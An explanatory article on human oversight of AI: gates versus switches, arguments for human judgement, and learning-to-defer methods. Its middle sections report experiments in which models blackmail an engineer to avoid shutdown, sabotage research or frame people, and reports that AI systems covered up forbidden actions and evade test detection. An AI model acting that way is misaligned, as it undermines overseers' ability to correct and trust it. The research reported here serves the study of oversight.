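# Building human awareness and judgement into advanced AI systems

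## What does it mean to build human judgement into an AI system?

Building human judgement into an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving people a part in the decisions it makes while it runs. The simplest design makes the system wait for a person's approval before it acts. In other designs, people and AI systems do research as a single team. The most ambitious proposals would join the two through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Supporters think close coupling of this sort is how advanced AI stays safe and useful to people. Critics call it unnecessary or too slow, and some think it makes systems more dangerous.

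Most of the systems in dispute run on language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write, answer questions or produce computer code. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps with little prompting. It searches files, runs programs, checks the results and chooses the next step. Agents are already ordinary working tools. The company Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A superintelligence is an AI that would outdo the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, and much of the disagreement about coupling is about what people could still add to such a system.

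*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. One of the main tools for preventing this is training from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

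Human judgement already goes into these systems. According to Voudouris and colleagues, people choose the training data, audit the finished model and watch over it while it works. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". It also says that people are fast becoming the weak link, because reviewers under time pressure make mistakes as outputs grow longer and more complex, and training then builds those mistakes into the system. Developers have begun to replace human ratings with ratings from other AI models, which weakens human feedback as a corrective, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

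Even good ratings are limited because people record them in advance, without seeing the situations that come up later. Proposals for coupling mostly concern people who take part as those situations arise, and the usual vocabulary for this is muddled.

### Gates and switches

Computer scientists use the term "human in the loop" for both an annotator whom a learning system queries for labels and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, although the two do quite different things. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting such cases by cause and effect, essentially by what happens if the person does nothing.

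A person is a human in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this position to a gate. A person is a human on the loop, and works like a switch, if the decision goes ahead without them but they could have stopped or changed it. The two positions are adjacent on an influential scale of automation levels from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, so the process continues even if the operator falls asleep. The scale treats this as one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change of kind.

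Both arrangements are in daily use. Amazon has reportedly used a gate, requiring junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Claude Code users can also use a gate by approving each of the agent's steps, but many move to a switch as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarised an Anthropic study of millions of interactions in February 2026, which found that experienced users let the agent run on automatic approval and interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

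Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they exercise judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because the process would halt without the click. Baum and Laux argue that an attentive person on the loop can protect better than a careless one in it, so they interpret the legal duty of human oversight in the European Union's AI Act as requiring preparation and a real ability to intervene.

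A human on the loop can correct an AI system before, during or after operation. Beforehand, a person can set limits on what the system may do. During operation, someone watches the system and can step in before a decision takes effect. Only this kind of correction can fix a particular decision. A reviewer who checks a whole day's decisions in one batch before their release is also correcting during operation, because the delay does not matter as long as no decision has taken effect. Afterwards, people can use logs and audits to change how the system behaves from then on, though this comes too late for the decisions under review.

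Baum and Laux count limits set beforehand as human involvement only if the limits belong to a live system in a specific setting and someone inspects the results and can revise the limits. These requirements separate such limits from ordinary design choices, which also constrain what a system will later do. By that standard, preferences that went into a model's training and that nobody revisits are design. Baum and Laux expect limits that meet the standard to remain workable for AI agents that are too fast, too opaque and too numerous for anyone to watch, but their paper does not test this prediction.

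One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but can at most adjust the sensitivity of the emergency brakes in advance. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

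### Judging beside the machine or through it

Two people in the same causal position can still think in very different ways. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the AI each form their own judgement, and the two are then combined. Baum and Laux give the example of breast cancer screening, where the AI flags likely abnormalities in mammograms, and the radiologist looks at the images, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgement takes shape partly through the AI's representations and could not have the same content without them. The example here is surgery with augmented reality, where a system merges earlier scans, live sensor data and the AI's classification of tissues into what the surgeon sees, revealing boundaries and danger zones that would otherwise be invisible.

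An arrangement between a person and an AI system is complementary if the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement independently. The two can depend on each other completely to finish a job and still be complementary, as long as each reaches its own judgement.

Either kind of judgement can go with either causal position, which gives four combinations. The radiologist is a gate with a complementary judgement if the patient gets no recommendation until the radiologist decides. The surgeon is a gate with a hybrid judgement, since the operation does not proceed unless the surgeon acts. Baum and Laux's example of a switch with a complementary judgement is a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots navigate and pick items by themselves unless the operator decides, from their own reading of the warehouse, to step in.

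The remaining combination, a switch with a hybrid judgement, is the least obvious. For example, a clinician supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds. But after long use, the clinician's sense of what a dangerous decline looks like has come to follow the system's predictive model, so the clinician thinks in the system's terms even when overruling an alert. Baum and Laux call this precarious because effective oversight needs some capacity for assessment that is independent of the system being overseen.

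A hybrid arrangement extends what a person can judge but in doing so weakens the person as an independent check, a trade-off that most discussions of "keeping humans involved" overlook. If the overlay draws a tissue boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon may have nothing to compare it with. The intensive care example also suggests that a complementary arrangement can become a hybrid one through years of use, without anybody redesigning it. Something similar may happen to people who do much of their thinking in conversation with a language model. Baum and Laux treat the difference between the two arrangements as one of degree and leave its measurement to empirical research, so it is hard to say where many real workplaces fall on the range.

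### Three meanings of awareness

Advocates of coupling often say that AI needs human awareness as well as human judgement. "Awareness" can mean at least three things, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley's theory divides it into perceiving the current state of things, understanding it and predicting what will come next, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) adopts this theory. Lived concern is having a human life, with people to care for and things to lose, and knowing from the inside what a decision would mean for someone. Consciousness is having experiences at all, such as feeling pain or seeing a colour.

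Arguments that people should catch a system's errors depend on those people having situation awareness. An operator who has stopped looking at the screens is conscious and has every human concern, but can't catch the system's errors. But situation awareness gives humans no special standing. Xu's framework uses the same steps of perceiving, understanding and predicting to describe the machine's processing, yet requires that ultimate authority stay with people. That requirement needs a separate defence, such as that the machine might be misaligned or that people are entitled to govern their own affairs.

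Arguments that people should set the goals, or weigh one value against another, usually rest on lived concern. Lived concern is a better basis for these arguments, but it does not lead to a single answer, and Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" among the bottlenecks in human supervision. Relying on lived concern also leaves open whether an AI could learn to predict human concerns well enough without sharing them.

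Fewer arguments depend on consciousness than the rhetoric suggests. Consciousness is essential only to the claim that experience itself contributes something to a decision that no unconscious system could supply, for example that nobody can properly weigh a loss without having felt one. Grinnell College's *Humans, AI, and the Long Horizon* combines this claim with lived concern, moving straight from saying that machines "do not live a human life" to saying that they do not experience joy or grief. One way to separate the two is to consider what would follow if an AI turned out to be conscious. The claim about experience would lose its force, but the case for human oversight would remain, because a conscious AI could also be misaligned, and its life, if it had one, would still not be a human life.

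### Fitts's list and Licklider's partnership

Engineers faced the question of what to leave to people well before AI systems existed. In 1951, ten psychologists advised the American authorities on the future of air traffic control in a report edited by Paul Fitts. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) listed what people and machines each did better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

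In this account, judgement lets an experienced controller handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar cases. Fitts and the other psychologists concluded that people with judgement are necessary to the extent that nobody has reduced the work to fixed procedures. They also sketched four possible roles for people: none at all, monitoring automatic equipment, performing certain critical functions, or keeping primary control with better instruments. They distrusted the monitoring role because people grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and someone who must take over in an emergency needs to understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. In their 1951 report, they warned against relying on what Baum and Laux call a human switch, and proposed instead that machines monitor people and block dangerous mistakes.

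Parts of the Fitts list are out of date, because machine learning brought inductive reasoning to computers and statistical prediction came to compete with human judgement. De Winter and Dodou (2011) acknowledge this in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but defend the list as a good approximation. Other critics objected to comparing people with machines at all, because the comparison measures people on a scale made for machines and overlooks how the two work together. Fitts himself came to think the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The deeper problem, he argued in 1962, is that once we understand how a person performs a function, we can presumably build a machine to do it, so a function that still needs a person only reflects a gap in psychology. Machine learning has made this problem worse, because a system can now learn an ability from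 examples without anyone understanding how people do it.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) was less interested in dividing work between people and computers than in a "very close coupling" of the two. He foresaw people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and evaluating the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that a single subject proves little, but the finding explains the hope that a fast machine could free people for the work that needed them. In some operations, he expected the two contributions to blend so completely that nobody could neatly separate them, which is close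 to what Baum and Laux now call hybrid.

Licklider distinguished partnerships between people and computers from "humanly extended machines", which included some large computer-centred systems of the time. Their operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". An engineer who clicks through approvals all day would fit that description. Research on synergy, where a person with AI does better than either alone, traces back to Licklider's paper. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) find that most present systems still let people do little more than validate, override or defer to a recommendation.

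Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then thought only brains could do, and expected symbiosis to last for a "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider inferred that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

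## Why keep human judgement if an AI could learn to predict it?

Licklider gave people the job of setting goals because machines could not yet do it. People who defend close coupling between humans and AI today are planning for systems that may outdo humans at almost everything, so they need a reason that would still hold if machines could set goals. One popular reason is that people and AI make different mistakes, but it could stop applying as AI improves. The other main arguments are based on where human values come from, people's right to decide, and how institutions and minds adapt to what they depend on.

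### Values that nobody can write down in full

An AI can serve people's values only if it knows what they are. Nobody can specify them completely in advance, because they change and because new situations raise questions nobody has considered. The system therefore has to keep consulting people. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend a version of this argument in *Human-AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight*. Their subject is amplification, the use of AI to help people judge questions that are too hard for them to judge alone.

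They also argue that, by definition, something is a human value only if people hold it, and an AI's action is aligned only if people would find it desirable. An action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, is not aligned with human values, however clever the AI's reasons. People are therefore the source of information about their values, though not necessarily a reliable one. Bridgers accepts that time pressure, poor incentives and lack of expertise can lead people to misjudge what they value or what their values imply.

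Bridgers gives the writing of a constitution, a written statement of the principles an AI is to follow, as an example of the kind of consultation the group has in mind. Carefully chosen people would answer and debate a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft, with examples of how it would apply, and the people would criticise it. The AI could object when a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier. Disagreements would bring out exceptions and trade-offs that nobody had thought to mention.

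Even agreed principles need interpreting, and current models do this inconsistently. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested AI judges, which are models that decide whether another model's answer breaks a rule. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin, a sleep aid, was safe for a 10-year-old. The answer called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when given the whole rulebook containing that rule. Almost all such inconsistencies were in the lenient direction, and they became more common as the rulebook grew. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

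So a principle can lose force inside a longer list without anyone deciding to weaken it, which is a good reason to have people check how an AI applies its rules. This is weaker evidence that the rules can't be specified, since training reduced the problem. The argument from unspecified values also doesn't settle how often an AI needs to consult people. If their values shift over decades, it might need to consult them only every few years, rather than have them approve each decision.

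### The right to decide

A second argument would apply even if a machine always chose as well as a person. People affected by a major decision are entitled to a say in it, and to someone who must answer for it by explaining it, putting it right or losing office over it. An AI cannot answer for a decision in this way, so people must keep authority over such decisions.

OpenAI adopts the conclusion as company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. It writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that society must settle how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that even the optimistic pictures of life after superintelligence leave people little room to govern themselves.

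Teslo criticises what opponents call handoverism, the view that humanity should let a very powerful AI take ultimate control of its future. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026. Williams doubts him because of his earlier writing and more explicit statements by Anthropic's other leaders.

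The claim about accountability is the weaker half of this argument. A company that runs an AI can pay damages and its directors can lose their jobs, so somebody can answer for a decision that no person made. The claim that people are entitled to a say is harder to satisfy this way, but it does not require a human to approve every step either. An elected minister has authority over thousands of decisions that officials make without asking, because the minister sets the terms and can withdraw the officials' powers. A human on the loop can have the same kind of authority over an AI, provided they are really able to withdraw its powers.

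### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the institutions drift away from what people want. Drift in one institution speeds up drift in the others, since companies that grow rich without workers can use the money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI plots to bring this about.

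Their clearest example is the state. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and comply voluntarily with the law, which gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to do either. In the economy, labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the total. Wages pay for much of that spending, so a collapse in wages would also weaken workers' power to steer production through what they buy. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities they ruined, but ideas that AI systems can pass among themselves might survive.

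Kulveit and colleagues claim that states' dependence on human beings limited the harm states could do, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This doesn't require past institutions to have been good. They acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide while still depending on human beings.

Dean Ball makes a similar argument about companies in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives Ball's own views. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rival firms whose staff use AI. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Once this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people. Ball leaves open whether people would then live well on the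 proceeds or matter less and less.

Both arguments depend on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped short of full substitution, institutions would still need people in some roles, and people would keep some bargaining power.

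The dependence argument also falls short of making the case for coupling. The old safeguard worked because nobody could do without people. A law that makes an AI wait for a human signature does not restore that dependence, since the company could do without the signature and would gain by lobbying to abolish the law. Such a law is an explicit control, like voting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit controls to weaken as people's economic power declines. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour on the scale they foresee. Coupling would fully meet their worry only if removing people made the system work worse. Otherwise it can delay the problem for as long as people have the political strength to keep the rule in force.

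### Adapting to each other

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that people and AI will have to shape a shared set of values together, which they call co-alignment. They think the approach of most alignment work, which treats human values as the fixed standard and adjusts the AI to fit them, cannot last. They expect that people will be unable to supervise a superintelligence well enough to impose values on it, that human values will keep changing, and that a superintelligence will be able and willing to revise the values it received.

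Zeng and colleagues propose combining outside supervision with changes to the AI itself. Automated tools would look for mismatches between the AI's values and people's, explain them and correct them, while people made the final decisions. Developers would also try to give the AI a sense of self, empathy and an ability to work out what others think and want, so that it cared about people without needing a rule for each case. The researchers want both because an AI that understands people's beliefs well can also deceive them more easily. They would start this work while people can still control AI. Once AI had reached at least human level, people and AI would design values together, and people would take on obligations too, such as respecting an AI's privacy.

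Mutual adaptation is hard to tell from surrender, because agreement between people and an AI looks the same whether the AI has learned what people care about or people have learned to want what the AI offers. Leaving the final decision to people helps less than it seems to, because by then the AI has influenced the values they use to decide. Hybrid arrangements have the same weakness, but here it affects a whole society. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees harmony with a superintelligence. They say that successful co-alignment would give it good reasons to live peacefully with people, but they do not show that it would act on those reasons.

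A small minority goes further and argues that full partnership between people and AI is the only stable future in which people still matter. On this view, an AI that people treat as a slave, an enemy, a prisoner or a god will eventually escape that role or make people irrelevant. Their model for a lasting partnership is the mitochondrion, a once free-living bacterium that became part of nearly every complex cell, so that it and the cell now need each other to survive. Designers would copy this mutual dependence, for example by building AI systems that cannot move money or operate machinery without approval from several separate human-supervised systems.

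Biology supports this argument less than its defenders suppose. Many species, such as flowering plants and their pollinators, have lived alongside each other for millions of years without merging. Mitochondria lost most of their genes to the host cell, and the comparison doesn't settle whether people would be the host or the mitochondrion. The proposed safeguards have the same problem as a legal requirement for signatures, because somebody would have to keep the AI dependent after it no longer needed to be.

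### The committee that never meets

In the comments on the DeepMind researchers' post, a reader called Charlie accepted that people are the source of human values but denied that anyone must keep asking them. Charlie argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, which a sufficiently capable AI can predict. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about the proposal at that time and use the prediction as feedback, so the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate.

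Charlie also doubted that efforts to make human judges more accurate would succeed. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the question. Charlie would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. Charlie thought a committee in the physical world was easier to manipulate than one that exists only within the AI's decision-making.

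If an AI's predictions always match the committee's verdicts, replacing the committee changes no outcome. But high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 plans, all of which the committee would reject, and its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. It will still wrongly predict approval for about ten of them. If it keeps drafting until it predicts approval, it will settle on one of those ten.

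Somebody also has to establish that the predictions are accurate, and Bridgers and colleagues argue that this takes human input. Auditors could get it by putting a random sample of cases to a real committee and comparing its verdicts with the AI's predictions. If they all match, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate is below about three divided by the number of cases sampled. To show that the AI errs less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 matching verdicts. The result would apply only to cases like those sampled, and only if the AI behaved the same way when nobody was checking.

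Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, not less often, as one might fear. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still had some value.

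People are still needed because the AI's predictions must be checked, but this supports only a modest role for them. Auditors can check a sample of decisions without having to approve each one before it takes effect. The DeepMind researchers accepted that a predictor with a proven record would need less human input, and they argued for involving people in training, evaluation and monitoring more than in live decisions.

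### How far trained values carry

How much checking an AI needs depends on whether the values it learned in some situations hold in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* by putting models in fictional dilemmas where an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

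They first tried the obvious remedy and trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set brought it to about 1 per cent. A set roughly one twenty-eighth the size did equally well, although its examples were quite unlike the test. In them, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these examples also misbehaved least in a broader audit.

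Narrow training can make a model look safer on a test than it is elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic had broadened its training methods.

Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account, written seven months after that of Kutasov and colleagues, is less encouraging, but the two Anthropic accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that values can carry over when developers choose the training well, and Lindsey reports that they often do not. Lindsey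 also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes failures harder to spot by reading what the model writes.

These experiments measured how models act, and an AI could predict human verdicts well and still act badly. Models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's test often had a fair idea of what people would think. They wrote that their plan might count as blackmail, then went ahead because their goal seemed more important. The prediction objection therefore holds only if the AI both predicts the committee's verdict and is reliably guided by it, and the evidence on the second condition is mixed.

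### Deliberation and consent

Charlie's prediction takes the date into account, and a good enough AI could predict people's discussion as well as their vote. So another reply to Charlie fails as it stands, namely that values change when people deliberate and there is therefore no verdict to predict until they have done so.

A better version of the argument is that people who never deliberate miss its effects on them. Members of a real committee hear each other's reasons, change their minds and carry their new views into the rest of their lives. None of this happens if an AI only predicts the meeting. After ten years of predicted meetings, the AI must predict the decisions of either the actual people, who have had no practice in deciding, or the hypothetical people they would have become by deliberating. Choosing between these is a value judgement, and so is choosing the reading list and order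 of speakers for the predicted discussion, which, as Charlie rightly says, affect the result.

The risk of manipulation does not settle the matter in Charlie's favour. An AI that can predict how a committee would respond to each wording can choose the one most likely to win approval, whether the committee is real or predicted. If the committee is real, outsiders can at least read what the AI submitted and tell the members what it left out.

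Many people would say that predicted consent is not consent. A surgeon who operates without asking has wronged a patient who would have said yes, and an accurate opinion poll does not elect a government. This objection rests on people's right to decide. Asking them gives them the chance to refuse, including for reasons that a predictor would classify as mistakes. The DeepMind researchers' definition cannot support the objection, because it is based on whether people would endorse an action under ideal conditions, which an AI could predict.

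Predicted consent can still justify some actions. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, and most people would want them to. People might also vote to let an AI act on its predictions in some area of life, and their consent to that arrangement would be real. The vote would justify the arrangement only while people could reverse it, and it would be hard to judge whether to reverse it without checking from time to time what the AI had done in their name. The argument about consent therefore supports the same design as the argument about accuracy, in which an AI acts by itself in most cases but people inspect its work and can take back its powers.

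### If the AI is aligned, and if it is not

The other main objection to coupling is that the person adds only delay, whether an advanced AI is aligned or misaligned. An aligned AI will do what people want without their help, and a misaligned one will ignore the person, deceive them or find a way round them.

OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The company therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could be loosened as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. This argument will persuade only those who value control for its own sake, because someone who cares solely about good outcomes can reply that a perfectly aligned AI would produce them.

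The dilemma's larger fault is that it treats alignment as all or nothing. The models that Kutasov and colleagues tested behaved well in most scenarios and badly in some. One model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Human review can be useful for models like these. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 30 of which would do serious harm, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, preventing 15 harms. If better training cuts the harmful actions to 10, the same reviewer prevents 5 but spends just as much time reviewing. If the agent is set on doing harm and knows what the reviewer looks for, the reviewer may prevent almost none.

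The dilemma therefore roughly holds at the two extremes, but not in the range between them, where current models fall. It also depends on people already knowing which kind of AI they have. They usually don't, and one of the few ways to find out is for a person to form an independent judgement and compare it with the AI's.

Human judgement can sometimes constrain a misaligned AI even if the AI is unwilling to listen. For example, a person can hold back a payment or a software release by withholding a password that the AI does not have. This works unless the AI can steal the password or mislead the person who holds it. Weak systems mostly cannot, but Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers can no longer assume that an AI will be unable to get past such a check.

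A person responsible for approving a superintelligence's actions would probably need help from other AI systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak favours using AI to monitor AI, and keeping well-aligned systems far enough ahead that they can contain the others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the other schemes for keeping people in charge either worse or too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

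## How can a system tell when to ask a person?

An AI that makes most decisions alone and leaves the rest to a person needs some way of deciding which ones to pass on. Researchers call passing a decision to a person deferral. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate for the cases that reach them and has no part in the others, so even a person with excellent judgement can't help with a case that the system should have deferred but didn't.

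### The price of a question

As a basic rule, a system should ask a person when the expected cost of its own errors exceeds the expected cost of the person's errors plus the cost of asking. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000, interrupting a person costs $20, and the person gets 5 per cent of such cases wrong. The expected cost of asking is then $20 plus 5 per cent of $1,000, or $70. If the system has an 8 per cent chance of error, the expected cost of acting alone is $80, so it should ask. At 6 per cent, the expected cost is only $60, so it should act. The break-even point is 7 per cent, which is the person's 5 per cent error rate plus the 2 per cent found by dividing the cost of asking by the cost of a mistake.

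*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same threshold for AI agents that can pass a task to a more reliable helper, and adds the cost of the remaining work. If finishing alone would cost another 30 in computing, and asking would save that, the agent should ask at any error rate above 4 per cent. An agent therefore has more reason to ask early in a long task than at the end.

The answer changes considerably if the rule ignores the person's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a version in which the person is always right. With the numbers above, the AI would then ask whenever its error rate was over 2 per cent, so it would hand over cases that it had a 3 per cent chance of getting wrong to someone who gets 5 per cent of them wrong.

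Answering a system's questions also takes more effort than the few seconds spent on each reply would suggest. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising coding agents demanding, even when their overall workload fell.

### Learning to defer

Average error rates are too crude for this rule, because a doctor who errs 5 per cent of the time overall may be nearly perfect on one disease and poor on another. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to choose case by case, which they called learning to defer. The training data contain past cases, the right answers and the decisions that a person made. For each case the model produces a prediction and a switch, s, which is 1 if it passes the case on and 0 if it does not. Training tries to minimise this quantity, added up over all the cases:

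(1 − s) × (loss from the model's prediction) + s × (loss from the person's decision)

A loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. Only one of the two terms in this loss counts in each case, so the model does best by setting the switch to itself or the person, whichever is likely to answer better.

Earlier research on models with a "reject option", which goes back to 1970, used a fixed penalty instead of the person's loss. Madras and the others proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person is equally good at every case. They differ when the person is worse at some cases than others. In one of their examples, a model has low confidence when diagnosing a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor is even worse at spotting it. A model with a fixed penalty would pass the case to the doctor, while one that has learned to defer would make the diagnosis itself.

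The formula is hard to use directly because the switch jumps between 0 and 1, and standard training methods need quantities that change smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, got round this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output, and the eleven outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for each training case is then:

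−log(probability on the right answer) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log(probability on "defer")

Where the person was wrong, the second term is zero, and the model can lower its loss only by putting more weight on the right answer. Where the person was right, putting more weight on "defer" also lowers the loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the person has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the model's best answer has 93 per cent, the ideal outputs are about 0.487 for "defer" and 0.477 for the answer, so the model defers. The method can also include a penalty for asking. If that penalty were 2 per cent of the penalty for a mistake, the two options would be equal, as in the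 first example.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs, using the recorded labels of ordinary annotators to simulate a person who was right about 95 per cent of the time. The combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. The model classified about half of the images itself and got 99.2 per cent of those right. Training the model to predict and defer at the same time helped most when data were scarce, because a limited model could specialise in the images the person found hard. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew only half the classes, the system scored 70 per cent, against 62 per cent for a system that compared the confidence of two separately trained models.

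Combining a model's judgement with a person's can also make a system less fair. In a test of detecting offensive tweets, the model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. For the simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the gap grew to 45 points.

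Much of the later work concerns guarantees. Mozannar and Sontag's proof assumes that any model can be chosen, and researchers later showed that when the model must come from a restricted family, minimising their loss can miss a flawless division of labour even if one exists. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proposes losses meant to cover both cases. Other work widens the choice, as in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), where the system picks among several experts, each a person or another model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) assigns each expert a fee, and the best choice is the one with the lowest sum of fee and expected error.

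In this general form, the cost rule sends a case to a person only when that is the lowest-cost option. Once the AI's error rate is below 7 per cent everywhere, the rule in the first example never sends a case to a person. The rule can't protect people's right to decide, so that has to be a separate requirement.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that how well people judge depends on the mixture of cases they receive. All these methods also assume that it doesn't. Deferral systems tend to hand people the rare kinds of case, because the model has seen few of them. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3 per cent of the training images. Three deferral methods set to hand over a tenth of all cases handed over between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare ones.

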